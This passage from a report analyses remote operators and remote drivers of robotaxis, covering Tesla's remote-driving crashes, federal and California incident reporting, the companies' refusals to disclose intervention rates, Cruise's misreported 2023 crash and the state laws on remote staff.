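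Tesla also reported its ADS as "Verified Engaged" in all five crashes, according to Motorhead. The entry may be correct even though it seems to contradict the narratives. NHTSA sorts crashes by the type of automation engaged before the crash began, and its reporting order covers crashes within 30 seconds of the system's use. An ADS could have been engaged, stopped the car and handed control to an operator within that time, so "Engaged" does not establish who was driving at impact. A count of ADS crashes will include some that a Tesla employee caused, but leaving them out would be worse because the public might never learn of them.

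Latency is a poor explanation for the three slowest crashes, because a car travelling at 1 mph moves only 13 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. The operators in Dallas and Austin were trying to get through narrow gaps and probably misjudged the clearance from the camera images. The operator in the July 2025 crash may instead have been hampered by not feeling the car move. A person in the car would have felt it climb the kerb before it reached the fence, whereas a remote operator might see only a tilt in the picture.

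A car's own sensors should also be able to detect four of the five objects: a fence, a barricade, an SUV and a dumpster. Either Tesla's software was not checking for obstacles while the operators drove, or its checks failed. When Steakley describes the safety limits on direct control, he mentions speed, acceleration, connection quality and the health of the vehicle's systems, but not obstacles. This supports classifying direct control as remote driving, since it seems that only the operator was effectively watching the road.

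Lambert, who edits Electrek, writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Crash reports leave out the takeovers that went well, so this would be true of any set of them. Five crashes would be a bad result from 50 takeovers and a very good one from 50,000. Electrek had acknowledged in July that nobody can calculate a rate, because Tesla does not disclose how often operators step in.

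Crash rates per mile can still be roughly compared. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles through September, and remote operators were driving in three of them. To match the software's crash rate, operators would have had to drive about an eighth of the distance, or 250,000 miles. At 10 mph, that would take 25,000 hours, which is hard to reconcile with a last resort that Tesla uses in rare cases. Remote operators almost certainly crash far more often per mile than the software, partly because they take over cars already stuck in alleys and dead ends, where an equally careful person in the driver's seat would also scrape more bumpers than on an open road.

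The crashes also revive the argument about automation levels. The chair of SAE's committee counts a car that needs remote driving past an obstruction as level 3, but Motorhead, though a critic, accepts that the crashes do not disqualify Tesla from level 4. Motorhead's reading seems better if the car first reaches a safe stop by itself, which is all that level 4 requires when a trip cannot continue. In four of the five crashes, according to the narratives, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. The crashes show that Tesla's service needs remote drivers, which is compatible with a level 4 ADS. Motorhead also found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, which is consistent with what both companies told Markey.

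### A company that sells remote driving

Vay, a company based in Berlin, opened a car rental service built on remote driving in Las Vegas in January 2024. A customer orders an electric car through an app, and a remote employee, whom Vay calls a "teledriver", drives the empty car to the customer using a steering wheel, pedals and screens. The customer then drives to their destination and gets out, and a teledriver takes the car to its next user or a parking space.

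A Vay teledriver does all the driving while the car is empty, and the customer does it during the rental, so it is always clear who is driving. A person drives every mile, so Vay has no intervention rate to conceal. Disclosure is easier for Vay than for Tesla because admitting that people drive its cars does not weaken its sales pitch. The main drawback of remote driving is that each moving car needs one person's full attention, and Waymo's 70 agents on duty could not drive 3,000 cars that way.

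### Should companies drive stuck cars remotely?

The best reason to allow remote driving is that stranded cars can hurt people, as when one delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut. Steakley wrote that direct control lets Tesla move a badly placed vehicle promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a field employee. Waymo knew of 62 retrievals in that power cut. If each had taken a remote driver ten minutes, which is only a guess, the whole job would have taken about ten hours of staff time, or two hours for five people. However, remote driving depends on a mobile network that may also work poorly during a power cut.

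The low speed removes much of the danger. A car at 10 mph has less than a sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, and the five known crashes did little damage. Tesla's Cybercab increases the need for remote driving because it has no fixed steering wheel.

Electrek objects that an operator on a mobile connection has a delayed, limited view and no physical feel for the car. The crashes, particularly the one in July 2025, support this objection. The operator also takes over when the software has already failed to find a way forward, and has to understand an unfamiliar scene from video.

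Remote driving also raises security concerns. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither its staff nor an intruder could control one. Tesla encrypts its connections and requires hardware-based authentication for operators, but an intruder who got past those protections might be able to steer the car. The danger is smaller if the car itself enforces the speed limit on remote driving, because the intruder could not take over at 30 mph or accelerate beyond 10 mph.

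Remote driving could also let a company put weaker software on the road, because a remote operator can drive the car out of trouble. Tesla refuses to publish its number of takeovers, which makes this hard to rule out. Companies that forbid remote driving, on the other hand, may leave a car blocking traffic when a slow, careful move of a few metres would have cleared the lane.

On balance, the case for allowing remote driving is strong at 2 or 3 mph and noticeably weaker at 10. Under the assumptions above, an operator needs about 1.2 metres to stop from 2 mph and more than 7 from 10 mph, when the car has 25 times as much energy. Judging by speed and injury, Tesla's two most serious remote-driving crashes happened at 8 and 9 mph. A lower limit would add little time when an operator moves a car a few metres out of a lane, though leaving a long dead-end street would take several minutes. The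 car should also keep braking for obstacles while a person steers it. At 1 mph, even a late warning from a working sensor would probably have prevented the collision with the dumpster.

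## How often people step in, and what companies report

To judge how much a robotaxi service depends on its remote staff, an outsider needs to know at least how often the cars request help and how often the answer changes what a car does. US companies must report crashes to the federal government, and in California they must also report stranded cars, hard braking and system failures. None of these reports yields a rate of remote assistance. Senator Markey asked seven companies for that rate in February 2026, and all declined to give it.

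### Crashes under the federal order

The main federal rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), usually called the Standing General Order. NHTSA issued the first version in June 2021 and trimmed the requirements in April 2025. The current version took effect that June and lasts until April 2028. It covers 106 companies, including robotaxi operators, chipmakers and parts suppliers.

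The order defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its braking allegedly made one vehicle hit another. The company must report the crash if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over.

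Companies must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag went off, or a vehicle was towed away. They must report lesser crashes by the 15th of the following month, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS vehicle was the only one involved, or the ADS vehicle did the striking. Companies therefore don't have to report another driver scraping a robotaxi and causing $800 in damage, but they do have to report a robotaxi touching a parked SUV at 0.4 mph, as a Tesla did in Dallas.

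An unverified allegation is enough to start the clock, which is probably why Tesla reported the Dallas pothole incident.

The previous version of the order covered every ADS crash and gave companies one day to report the worst ones. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency dropped the one-day deadline because its own follow-up often came several days later. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report some minor crashes, so crash counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

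NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems (ADS). The California State Assembly counted 927 in the 12 months before June 2026, so the agency is either allowing for much larger fleets or estimating high.

The order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The order also doesn't cover near misses, traffic violations or stalled cars. When a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin after a remote agent's wrong answer, the order did not require a report because the car hit nothing. Remote staff appear in this data only if a crash happens and the company mentions them.

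### Who withholds the narrative

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields of the crash form: the version of the automation software, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. To withhold part of a narrative, a company ticks a box, puts brackets around the text and sends the agency a supporting letter and certificate. The public version shows a notice in place of the bracketed words. NHTSA asks companies to bracket as little as possible and does not promise to accept the claim.

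The narrative field matters most because the other fields record what happened without explaining it. Tesla redacted its narratives until May 2026, and the public could not tell from the other fields that a remote operator had driven a car into the Austin barricade.

Tesla has continued to publish narratives since then, including the one about the pothole, which The Machine Record reproduces. Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they do not seek confidential treatment for theirs. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* (2026) shows a Waymo narrative from Las Vegas that masks the day and the street names but gives a complete account of who hit whom. The mask differs from the notice that replaces confidential business information, so it is probably meant to protect the privacy of the people involved.

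Consumer Reports objected in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that companies can still redact details that researchers need. It also cited its January 2026 survey, in which 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. The question did not cover whether the public should be able to read those reports.

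NHTSA received 14 comments on the order in spring 2026, most of them in favour of extending it, and decided to leave it unchanged. Tesla therefore makes its narratives public by choice, and could start claiming confidentiality again.

### Why California dropped disengagement reports

California's best-known measure of human help used to be the disengagement, which meant switching off the ADS during a test because it had failed or because a person had to take over for safety. Companies with testing permits reported their disengagements and test miles every year, and it was tempting to rank the companies by miles per disengagement. The April 2026 rules ended the requirement because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

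One difficulty was deciding which takeovers to count. Under the Assembly's definition, a takeover counted only if the technology had failed or safety required it. The California DMV describes the same rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If the Assembly and the DMV read the rule differently, companies probably did too.

The measure also made cautious companies look worse. Suppose two companies have identical software that would crash once every 10,000 miles if nobody intervened. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they have a doubt, and they do so every 1,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over every 5,000 miles. The second company looks five times better, but its drivers leave themselves less time to prevent a crash. A company can also improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban streets.

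Disengagement counts included very little remote assistance, because the automated driving system (ADS) stays on while it takes advice. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020, or about one every 29,000 miles. In a footnote to its letters to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) compared that figure with the account of an anonymous former Waymo remote operator, who reportedly had to "disengage" the system and intervene about 30 times a day. The office calls the discrepancy unclear. The most likely explanation is that the operator used "disengage" loosely to mean answering the car's requests. If so, both figures could be right, and Waymo's left out nearly all the remote help.

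Finally, the requirement did not apply to companies operating under a deployment permit, which they need to charge passengers. All the companies in California drove a total of about nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone averaged about 22 million miles a year in the state between 2023 and September 2025, so the reports left out much of the state's automated driving.

Companies had their own reasons for wanting the change, but their criticism of disengagements was correct. The department says they were "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting and recommended the measure of system failures that replaced it.

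### What California collects now

California's new rules replace the disengagement report with four other reports. Companies must also submit their crash reports to the state in the federal format, whichever permit they hold, and must keep doing so even if the federal government drops its crash-reporting order.

| Report | What triggers it | Permits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the ADS from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Testing and deployment | Takeovers when nothing has malfunctioned but the software has chosen badly |
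| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active lane and cannot go on until a person retrieves it or drives it away | Testing and deployment | Stops that end with remote advice |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only | Slower city streets |
| Mileage | All driving | Testing and deployment | Any human help |

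System-failure reporting depends on what a company regards as a malfunction. The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so in one sense it worked as designed. If the test driver had braked in time, Uber could have argued that there was no malfunction to report. But the definition also covers situations where the ADS's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which gives the department some room to disagree.

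Hard braking gives some indication of how well the software anticipates trouble, but no information about remote staff. A car braking at exactly 5 m/s² takes 0.6 seconds to slow by 3 m/s, so the speed condition is slightly stricter than the half-second one. The department dropped a proposal to make companies explain the cause of each event, which it judged too burdensome, but they must still list what kind of object triggered the braking.

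Immobilization reports come closest to recording remote help. A company must report how many minutes the car was stopped, how it tried to move the car before a person drove it, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. It must also report whether several of its cars were stuck at once. Detailed answers would show which remote fixes failed.

The new definition doesn't require companies to report problems that remote staff fix successfully. For the San Francisco power cut, Waymo would have had to report roughly the 62 retrievals it knew of, but not the other 1,531 stops of two minutes or more, which also held up traffic.

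The definition also requires a company to report an immobilization when a remote driver steers a stuck car out of a traffic lane, but not when a remote assistant draws a path and the ADS follows it, even if the car blocked the lane for just as long. This gives companies a modest reason to prefer advice over remote driving, which may be what the state wants, but it makes their figures hard to compare.

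The department can demand details of a particular incident, including one involving remote staff, but none of its regular reports includes the number of requests for assistance. The new rules also leave in place the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law-firm publication.

### Seven refusals

Markey asked the companies how often their cars start remote sessions, per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of those sessions human input changes the car's driving plan.

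McNamara wrote that Waymo keeps detailed metrics on requests by city and time of day, and that the rate per mile has fallen materially, but he gave neither the old rate nor the new one. Steakley, answering for Tesla, skipped question 1(c) and closed with a general paragraph about trade secrets. Interiano wrote that the frequency of Aurora's sessions "varies". Motional and Zoox described how their assistance works without giving a rate.

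Trade secrecy was the most common reason for withholding the numbers. McNamara argued that competitors would learn from them how Waymo's engineering is progressing and how it plans to grow. That is plausible for the detailed metrics, since a rival could learn which cities and hours give Waymo trouble. A single national figure each quarter would reveal far less and be no more sensitive than the crash reports that NHTSA already publishes. Waymo is also somewhat inconsistent about what it treats as secret. McNamara listed operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential in the same letter that gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet, from which a reader can estimate the ratio.

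Nuro's James Owens said that specific details could create security vulnerabilities or compromise privacy. This is a sound reason to withhold network designs or video, but publishing an average probably wouldn't help anyone attack a car.

Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility made a better argument, writing that companies do not measure assistance in a standard way, so their numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". She is right, since approving a plan for a stopped Motional car and confirming something for a Waymo that could have proceeded anyway are different amounts of help. But that is a reason to define what counts as a session, and the industry could agree on a definition, as it already has for remote assistance in the AVSC document that Aurora helped lead.

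DuPuis also wrote that the rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that past results do not indicate future performance. Crash rates change for the same reason. Regular, dated reports would solve this problem and let a company show its improvement.

McNamara also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging the ADS, because the ADS resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. He is right that a raw count would exaggerate Waymo's dependence on people. The second half of Markey's question matters for this reason, as it concerns only the sessions that changed the car's plan, but Waymo declined to answer that half too.

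Publishing request rates is open to another objection, which none of the seven companies raised. If the public judged companies by these rates, companies would have an incentive to program their cars to ask for help less often, even where asking is safer. Disengagement reports had the same flaw. Waymo's software update after the power cut shows how easily a company can lower its rate. A published rate would therefore need to come with some measure of the mistakes and delays that follow when a car does not get help.

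These objections are much weaker for remote driving. It is clear whether a person took over the steering, so Tesla does not need an industry standard to count its takeovers. Every takeover involves a person, so the count would not include problems the cars resolved by themselves. Senator Edward J. Markey's office called Tesla's silence "especially concerning" because Tesla's staff can drive the cars, and this criticism is justified.

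Several companies left open sharing more in private. Aurora offered a briefing, Tesla suggested discussing other channels, and McNamara objected to disclosing information in a letter that could become public without legal protection. A regulator could take up these offers. The California DMV already receives confidential safety documents and binds its outside experts to secrecy. Private disclosure would help regulators but would not inform riders or investors.

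### Working backwards from seventy agents

Waymo's staffing figures imply that its agents can give at most about 10.6 seconds of help per mile on average. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a combined 42.3 million seconds a week (70 agents × 168 hours × 3,600 seconds), spread over four million miles.

Calculating a request rate from this takes two more numbers, which Waymo has not published: the average number of seconds a session occupies an agent, *s*, and the fraction of their time that agents are busy, *u*. The cars travel *s* / (10.6 × *u*) miles between sessions. If sessions took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, there would be one session every 5.7 miles. A ride accounts for about ten miles of driving, including the empty miles between passengers, so that would be nearly two sessions per ride.

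Other assumptions that fit the same 70 agents give very different answers.

| Average session | Share of time agents are busy | Sessions per week | Miles between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 80% | 3.4 million | 1.2 |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 710,000 | 5.7 |
| 30 seconds | 20% | 280,000 | 14 |
| 2 minutes | 10% | 35,000 | 113 |

The highest rate in the table is nearly 100 times the lowest, but both are possible. McNamara's statement that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" suggests short sessions, which would mean more sessions for the same workload. Agents could also be busy 80% of the time while only about one request in 20 had to wait, if requests arrive at random and any of the 70 agents can take any request.

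On the other hand, Waymo may keep many agents idle to handle a sudden rush of requests. The 70 may also include some members of its Event Response Team. The pool is not fully shared, because each agent is certified only for certain types of request.

The former operator's figure of 30 interventions a day provides a rough check. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 1,470 eight-hour shifts a week. At 30 interventions per shift, they would handle about 44,000 a week, or one every 91 miles, which is close to the bottom row. But the 30-a-day figure comes from one anonymous person who worked for a much smaller service by 2021, and a small service tends to have idle staff.

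The calculation also covers only requests that take up an agent's time. If the ADS resolves 80% of requests before anyone looks at them, one answered request every 5.7 miles implies one request of any kind every 1.1 miles. Some answered requests, such as cleanliness checks, have nothing to do with driving. The staffing ratio therefore gives almost no indication of how often the cars need help on the road.

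### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, said in November 2023 that its cars triggered a remote assistance session about every four to five miles. It published this rate only after a newspaper reported on its reliance on staff. Cruise had roughly one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that the cars were receiving assistance 2–4% of the time and that many requests resolved themselves before a person looked at them.

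These figures are reasonably consistent. A car averaging 10 mph in city traffic takes 27 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 2–4% of that time is 32 to 65 seconds per session. The 30 seconds assumed for Waymo is close to the low end of the range calculated from Cruise's figures.

Waymo now has one agent for about 43 cars, which suggests but doesn't prove that its cars need less help than Cruise's did. At an average of 20 mph, Waymo's agents could attend to its cars for up to about 6% of the cars' driving time, well above Cruise's 2–4%. A large fleet can also manage with fewer agents per car than a small one, because agents who would otherwise be idle can help during a rush in another city. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the two figures that Cruise did.

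Cruise's rate of one session every four or five miles could come from a cautious system that often requests confirmation or from a poor one that keeps getting stuck. Nobody outside the company could tell which without knowing how many of the remote operators' answers changed the car's plan, so the rate alone did not establish that the cars were unsafe.

### How Cruise misreported a crash

Cruise had already agreed with the California DMV to halve its fleet when it gave those figures. The agreement came in August 2023, after the company's cars had blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire engine.

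On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her further. Cruise later explained that the software had misread the impact as a collision with the side of the car and was trying to pull over, a manoeuvre that is supposed to leave the car in a minimal risk condition.

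Cruise's first report of the crash to NHTSA left out the dragging, which its staff already knew about. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The DMV alleged that Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop, and said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise disputed this. Lawyers it hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it. Even by their account, staff relied on the video to reveal the dragging and did not mention it themselves, so Cruise let officials leave a meeting without the most important fact about the crash.

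Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. In an agreement with the Justice Department, it also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The California Public Utilities Commission collected another $112,500, bringing the total to about $2.1 million. The Standing General Order now allows civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The $1.5 million NHTSA penalty was roughly 1% of the current maximum.

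Losing the permits harmed Cruise much more. It never regained permission to run without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

More fields on the form would probably not have prevented the omission, since Cruise filled in the form and left the dragging out of the narrative. The narrative is the field with room for such an event, and it is also one of the few that a company may redact. If Cruise had redacted it, the public could not have noticed what was missing. The case is also a reason to have more than one regulator collect the same data. California found out because two agencies compared what Cruise had told them.

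### What a comparable measure would count

Published proposals contain most of what standardised reporting would need. Markey's question covers the number of remote assistance sessions per mile or trip and the share that changed the car's plan. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), his AV Safety Data Act would require reports of mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries. These would provide national mileage for calculating rates and a count of stalled cars, but the Act does not include remote assistance. California's reporting templates include a dictionary defining each field and its units, the kind of standardisation that May Mobility said was missing.

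The cases in the earlier sections can be used to test what such a measure needs to include. The table applies California's rules to all of them, although some happened in Texas.

| Event | Federal crash order | California's new reports | What a fuller measure would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car passes a school bus after an agent's wrong answer | Nothing | Nothing | An answer that changed the plan and was wrong |
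| A car waits three minutes at a dark junction, gets an answer and drives on | Nothing | Nothing | An answered request and a long wait |
| A car blocks a lane until a crew drives it away | Nothing | Immobilization | A long wait and a retrieval |
| A remote driver moves a stuck car out of a lane without hitting anything | Nothing | Immobilization | A remote takeover and its distance |
| A remote driver hits a dumpster | Crash | Crash | A remote takeover that ended in a crash |
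| A car sends a question and resolves it before anyone answers | Nothing | Nothing | A request that needed no person |

Counting these events separately matters because the fleet that sends more requests may depend less on people. Suppose one fleet sends 200 requests per 1,000 miles. The ADS resolves 180 of them, agents answer 20, and four answers change what the car does. Another fleet sends only 50 requests over the same distance, but agents answer 45 and change the plan in 40. The first fleet looks four times as dependent on people when measured by requests, but the second is ten times as dependent when measured by changed plans. A company with the first fleet's record therefore has good reason to publish the full breakdown rather than only the number of requests.

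Companies would also need a common test for whether an agent's answer changed the car's plan. This is fairly easy for a suggested path, because the car can log its plan before the answer arrives and what it does afterwards. It is harder for a factual question, such as whether a school bus is loading, because the car may have had no settled plan until it received the answer. Engineers could replay the recorded scene without the answer to see what the automated driving system would have done. Such replays depend on assumptions about other road users, but these matter less when the car is standing still than when it is about to crash. Waymo already records every interaction between an agent and a car, according to McNamara.

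The rate of remote help requests per mile should exclude miles with a safety driver or monitor on board, because that person may solve a problem before the car requests help. Results by city would be more informative than a national average. Companies that consider city figures commercially sensitive could give them to regulators and publish only the total.

A company could still improve its figures by having its cars request help less often, or by renaming some requests as notifications. Records of long waits and wrong answers would reveal some of this if someone outside the company checked them. For example, Waymo's auditors could compare a random sample of 1,000 answers with the recorded video. If ten were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%, which is precise enough to show whether agents are nearer to one mistake in 50 answers or one in 200. None of the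 seven companies has published anything similar.

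## Laws on remote staff and on who answers for the vehicle

Traffic codes are based on one person driving each car, and they give that person many duties. The driver must hold a licence, obey signals and pay the fine for running a red light, and may owe damages or face prosecution after a crash. In a robotaxi, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the driving task, a remote agent may give it guidance when needed, and a company trains the agent and maintains the software. Legislators have to assign each duty, and most have given the larger share to the company.

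### Who counts as the driver

In November 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, asked NHTSA how federal equipment standards applied to a car without a steering wheel. The agency replied in February 2016 that it would treat the software as the "driver" when interpreting those standards. This interpretation helped engineers work out what the rules required of the car, but it did not settle who pays for a violation, because software cannot pay a fine or have a licence suspended.

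State law covers traffic violations. California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. A "person" can be a company, so when a Waymo car has no one in the driver's seat, the operator is presumably Waymo. A remote agent who tells the car which lane is closed has not engaged the technology, because the car was already driving itself.

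The California DMV's rules define a driver as the natural person who drives the vehicle, or has physical control of it, when it is not in autonomous mode. That definition seems to cover a remote driver steering by video, as well as a safety driver who has taken the wheel. Safety drivers must obey traffic laws even while the ADS is engaged, so removing them shifts much of the responsibility for violations from an employee to the company.

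Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic law purposes, wherever the owner is. Waymo was therefore responsible for the violation that resulted when an agent in Michigan wrongly told one of its cars in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. That seems right, because Waymo trained the agent, worded the question the agent was asked, and designed the software to act on a single answer.

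Compensation depends less on who counts as the driver. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, and a manufacturer for defects in its product, so an injured person can usually sue the company whether the agent or the software was at fault. Getting compensation is harder when several companies share a service. In the planned Bay Area robotaxi, Nuro supplies the driving software, Lucid the car and Uber the customers, and each could blame another. California requires any company testing autonomous vehicles there to show it can pay $5 million in damages.

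Criminal law is the least settled area. A remote agent who gives a wrong answer has no steering wheel, brake or clear view of the road, all of which Rafaela Vasquez had as the safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash. A defence lawyer would also point out that the automated driving system made the final decision. If a prosecutor charged an agent who had seconds to answer an ambiguous question, the criticism that the nearest human takes the blame would be stronger than it was in Vasquez's case.

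### California's licence and training rules

California regulates remote staff as well as the companies that employ them, and it is stricter with those who drive.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Each person needs one | No individual permit |
| Licence | Held for at least three years, and valid for the type of vehicle | Any valid driver's licence |
| Driving record | Same limits as a safety driver on violation points, at-fault injury crashes and drink- or drug-driving | No limits |
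| Training | Certification for each remote driving task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No specific rule |
| Staffing | Company must describe when remote driving may happen and who is available | Company must describe how it decides how many agents it needs |

Most of these rules match what the companies say they already do. Steakley wrote that Tesla's remote operators must have held a US licence for three years and keep a clean record, and that a typical shift includes 7.5 hours of active work. Waymo tests its agents on each type of request. The rules would mainly affect new companies with lower standards and established companies whose standards fall.

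California's rules apply to vehicles on the state's roads, wherever the remote staff work. They cover an agent in the Philippines who advises a Waymo in San Francisco, but not the work some Tesla operators do in Palo Alto to support cars in Austin.

Because the requirements differ so much, it matters which job a person has. The DMV aligned both definitions with SAE International's after the industry objected to earlier drafts, according to its Final Statement of Reasons. A company whose staff "nudge" stuck cars a few feet would have an obvious reason to call them assistants. The DMV can challenge that label because applications for driverless testing must describe the screens and controls that remote staff use and include photographs of them. A steering wheel or joystick in those photographs would make the label hard to defend.

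Both kinds of remote staff must be able to immobilize the vehicle, follow instructions from police and firefighters, and bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its own path. A stop command that the ADS could overrule would hardly meet this requirement, which limits the companies' usual assurance that the ADS can refuse whatever an agent suggests. Aurora's trucks do not accept remote braking, but the company could presumably comply by having the ADS brake when it receives the command.

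According to the California State Assembly, remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, while remote drivers of cars have no limit on their hours. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day. A remote driver of a car could therefore legally work longer than an Uber driver, although watching a delayed video feed is probably more tiring than looking through a windscreen.

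California sets no maximum latency and no minimum number of agents. The department judges whether the delays that a company states in its safety case are acceptable. Having no fixed limit is reasonable for latency, because how much delay matters depends on the task, but it is riskier for staffing. A company's method for choosing the number of agents can look sound on an ordinary day and fail in a power cut, as Waymo's did in December 2025.

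The state did set time limits for emergencies. Besides answering officials' calls within 30 seconds, a company must order its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. San Francisco's emergency services had asked Waymo for much the same thing after the power cut, and Waymo had not committed to it. A company can lose its permit if its cars do not comply with such a message, according to the California DMV.

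### Notices to the company

A police officer who stops a driverless car has nobody to ticket, so California created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" that the officer addresses to the company. The Assembly's briefing gives January 1, 2026 as the start date, but the binding regulation sets it at July 1, 2026, when the emergency response duties from the same 2024 state law also began.

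After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are kept. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The Assembly's paper objects that police need not send the DMV their own copy. Under the regulation, this is true only of traffic stops, where the DMV depends on the company to report itself. An officer who writes a notice without stopping the car must send the DMV a copy.

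The notice carries no set penalty. A human driver who collects enough tickets pays fines and eventually loses their licence, but the Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. The DMV can demand video and sensor data about the incident and can restrict the permit, but no fixed number of notices requires it to act.

A fixed number of notices would be hard to choose. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, roughly what 330 people drive in a year at 12,000 miles each. A fleet that broke the law far less often than human drivers would still collect more notices in a month than any person could in a lifetime. Notices per million miles would be a fairer test, and California's new mileage reports make it possible to calculate. However, the notice form does not have to record whether a remote agent advised the car, so the department would have to ask.

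The DMV can now require a company to put a test driver or "support personnel" back in the vehicle, and it can limit that requirement to certain conditions, such as night driving or heavy rain. It can also shrink a fleet or limit its hours or area. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once. The company can demand a hearing.

The rules do not define "support personnel", so the department could perhaps accept an employee in the passenger seat. That might be enough for cars that keep stalling in traffic, since the employee could change seats and drive away, but not for cars that steer into the wrong lane.

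### No federal standard

The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles and left drivers to the states. Remote assistance fits neither category well, and NHTSA has no general standard for who may do the job, how fast the connection must be or how many cars one person may support.

NHTSA has set conditions in at least one case. Zoox runs its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, under a federal demonstration exemption. Nalevanko wrote that the exemption expressly permits Zoox to use its remote guidance staff and comes with training and reporting requirements. So NHTSA can regulate remote staff when a company needs its permission. Waymo and Tesla have put ordinary cars with steering wheels on the road, which don't need this exemption.

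On March 31, 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published its findings on remote staff and a letter urging NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. A letter from one senator does not oblige the agency to do so. Markey also said he was working on a bill that would set standards for latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff, but no text was available yet.

In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district lies just south of San Francisco, introduced another bill that goes further, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Supporters say it would create national standards to stop autonomous vehicles from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Pho (2026) cautions in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that it would do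 so "on paper".

Mullin has introduced his bill, but a bill also needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature to become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and Mullin would then have to introduce his again.

### Texas and Minneapolis

For years Texas let companies run driverless cars with little more than insurance and registration. A law passed in 2025 requires them to get state authorization, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles began enforcing that requirement in May 2026. Companies must certify that their cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. They must also give emergency services a plan that explains how to reach the company's support staff. The department can restrict or withdraw the authorization of a company whose cars endanger the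 public.

Local reporters presented the law as a response to the growing number of driverless cars and incidents involving them. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentioned a Waymo that tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way in March and another that drove into floodwater in April.

The Texas law has no counterpart to California's permits for remote drivers. This omission is significant because all five known crashes with a Tesla remote operator apparently at the controls happened in Texas. Tesla answers for those crashes as the vehicle's operator, but the state does not test or license the people who were steering. Texas also bars its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles, so Austin could not set its own requirements for remote drivers.

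Minnesota has no specific rules for autonomous vehicles, and Minneapolis tried to write its own. In September 2026, council member Robin Wonsley and three colleagues proposed a rule that would have required companies to get a city licence and put a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, in the driver's seat of every driverless vehicle. The sponsors cited traffic safety and the livelihoods of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers, Timar-Wilcox (2026) reported in *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027.

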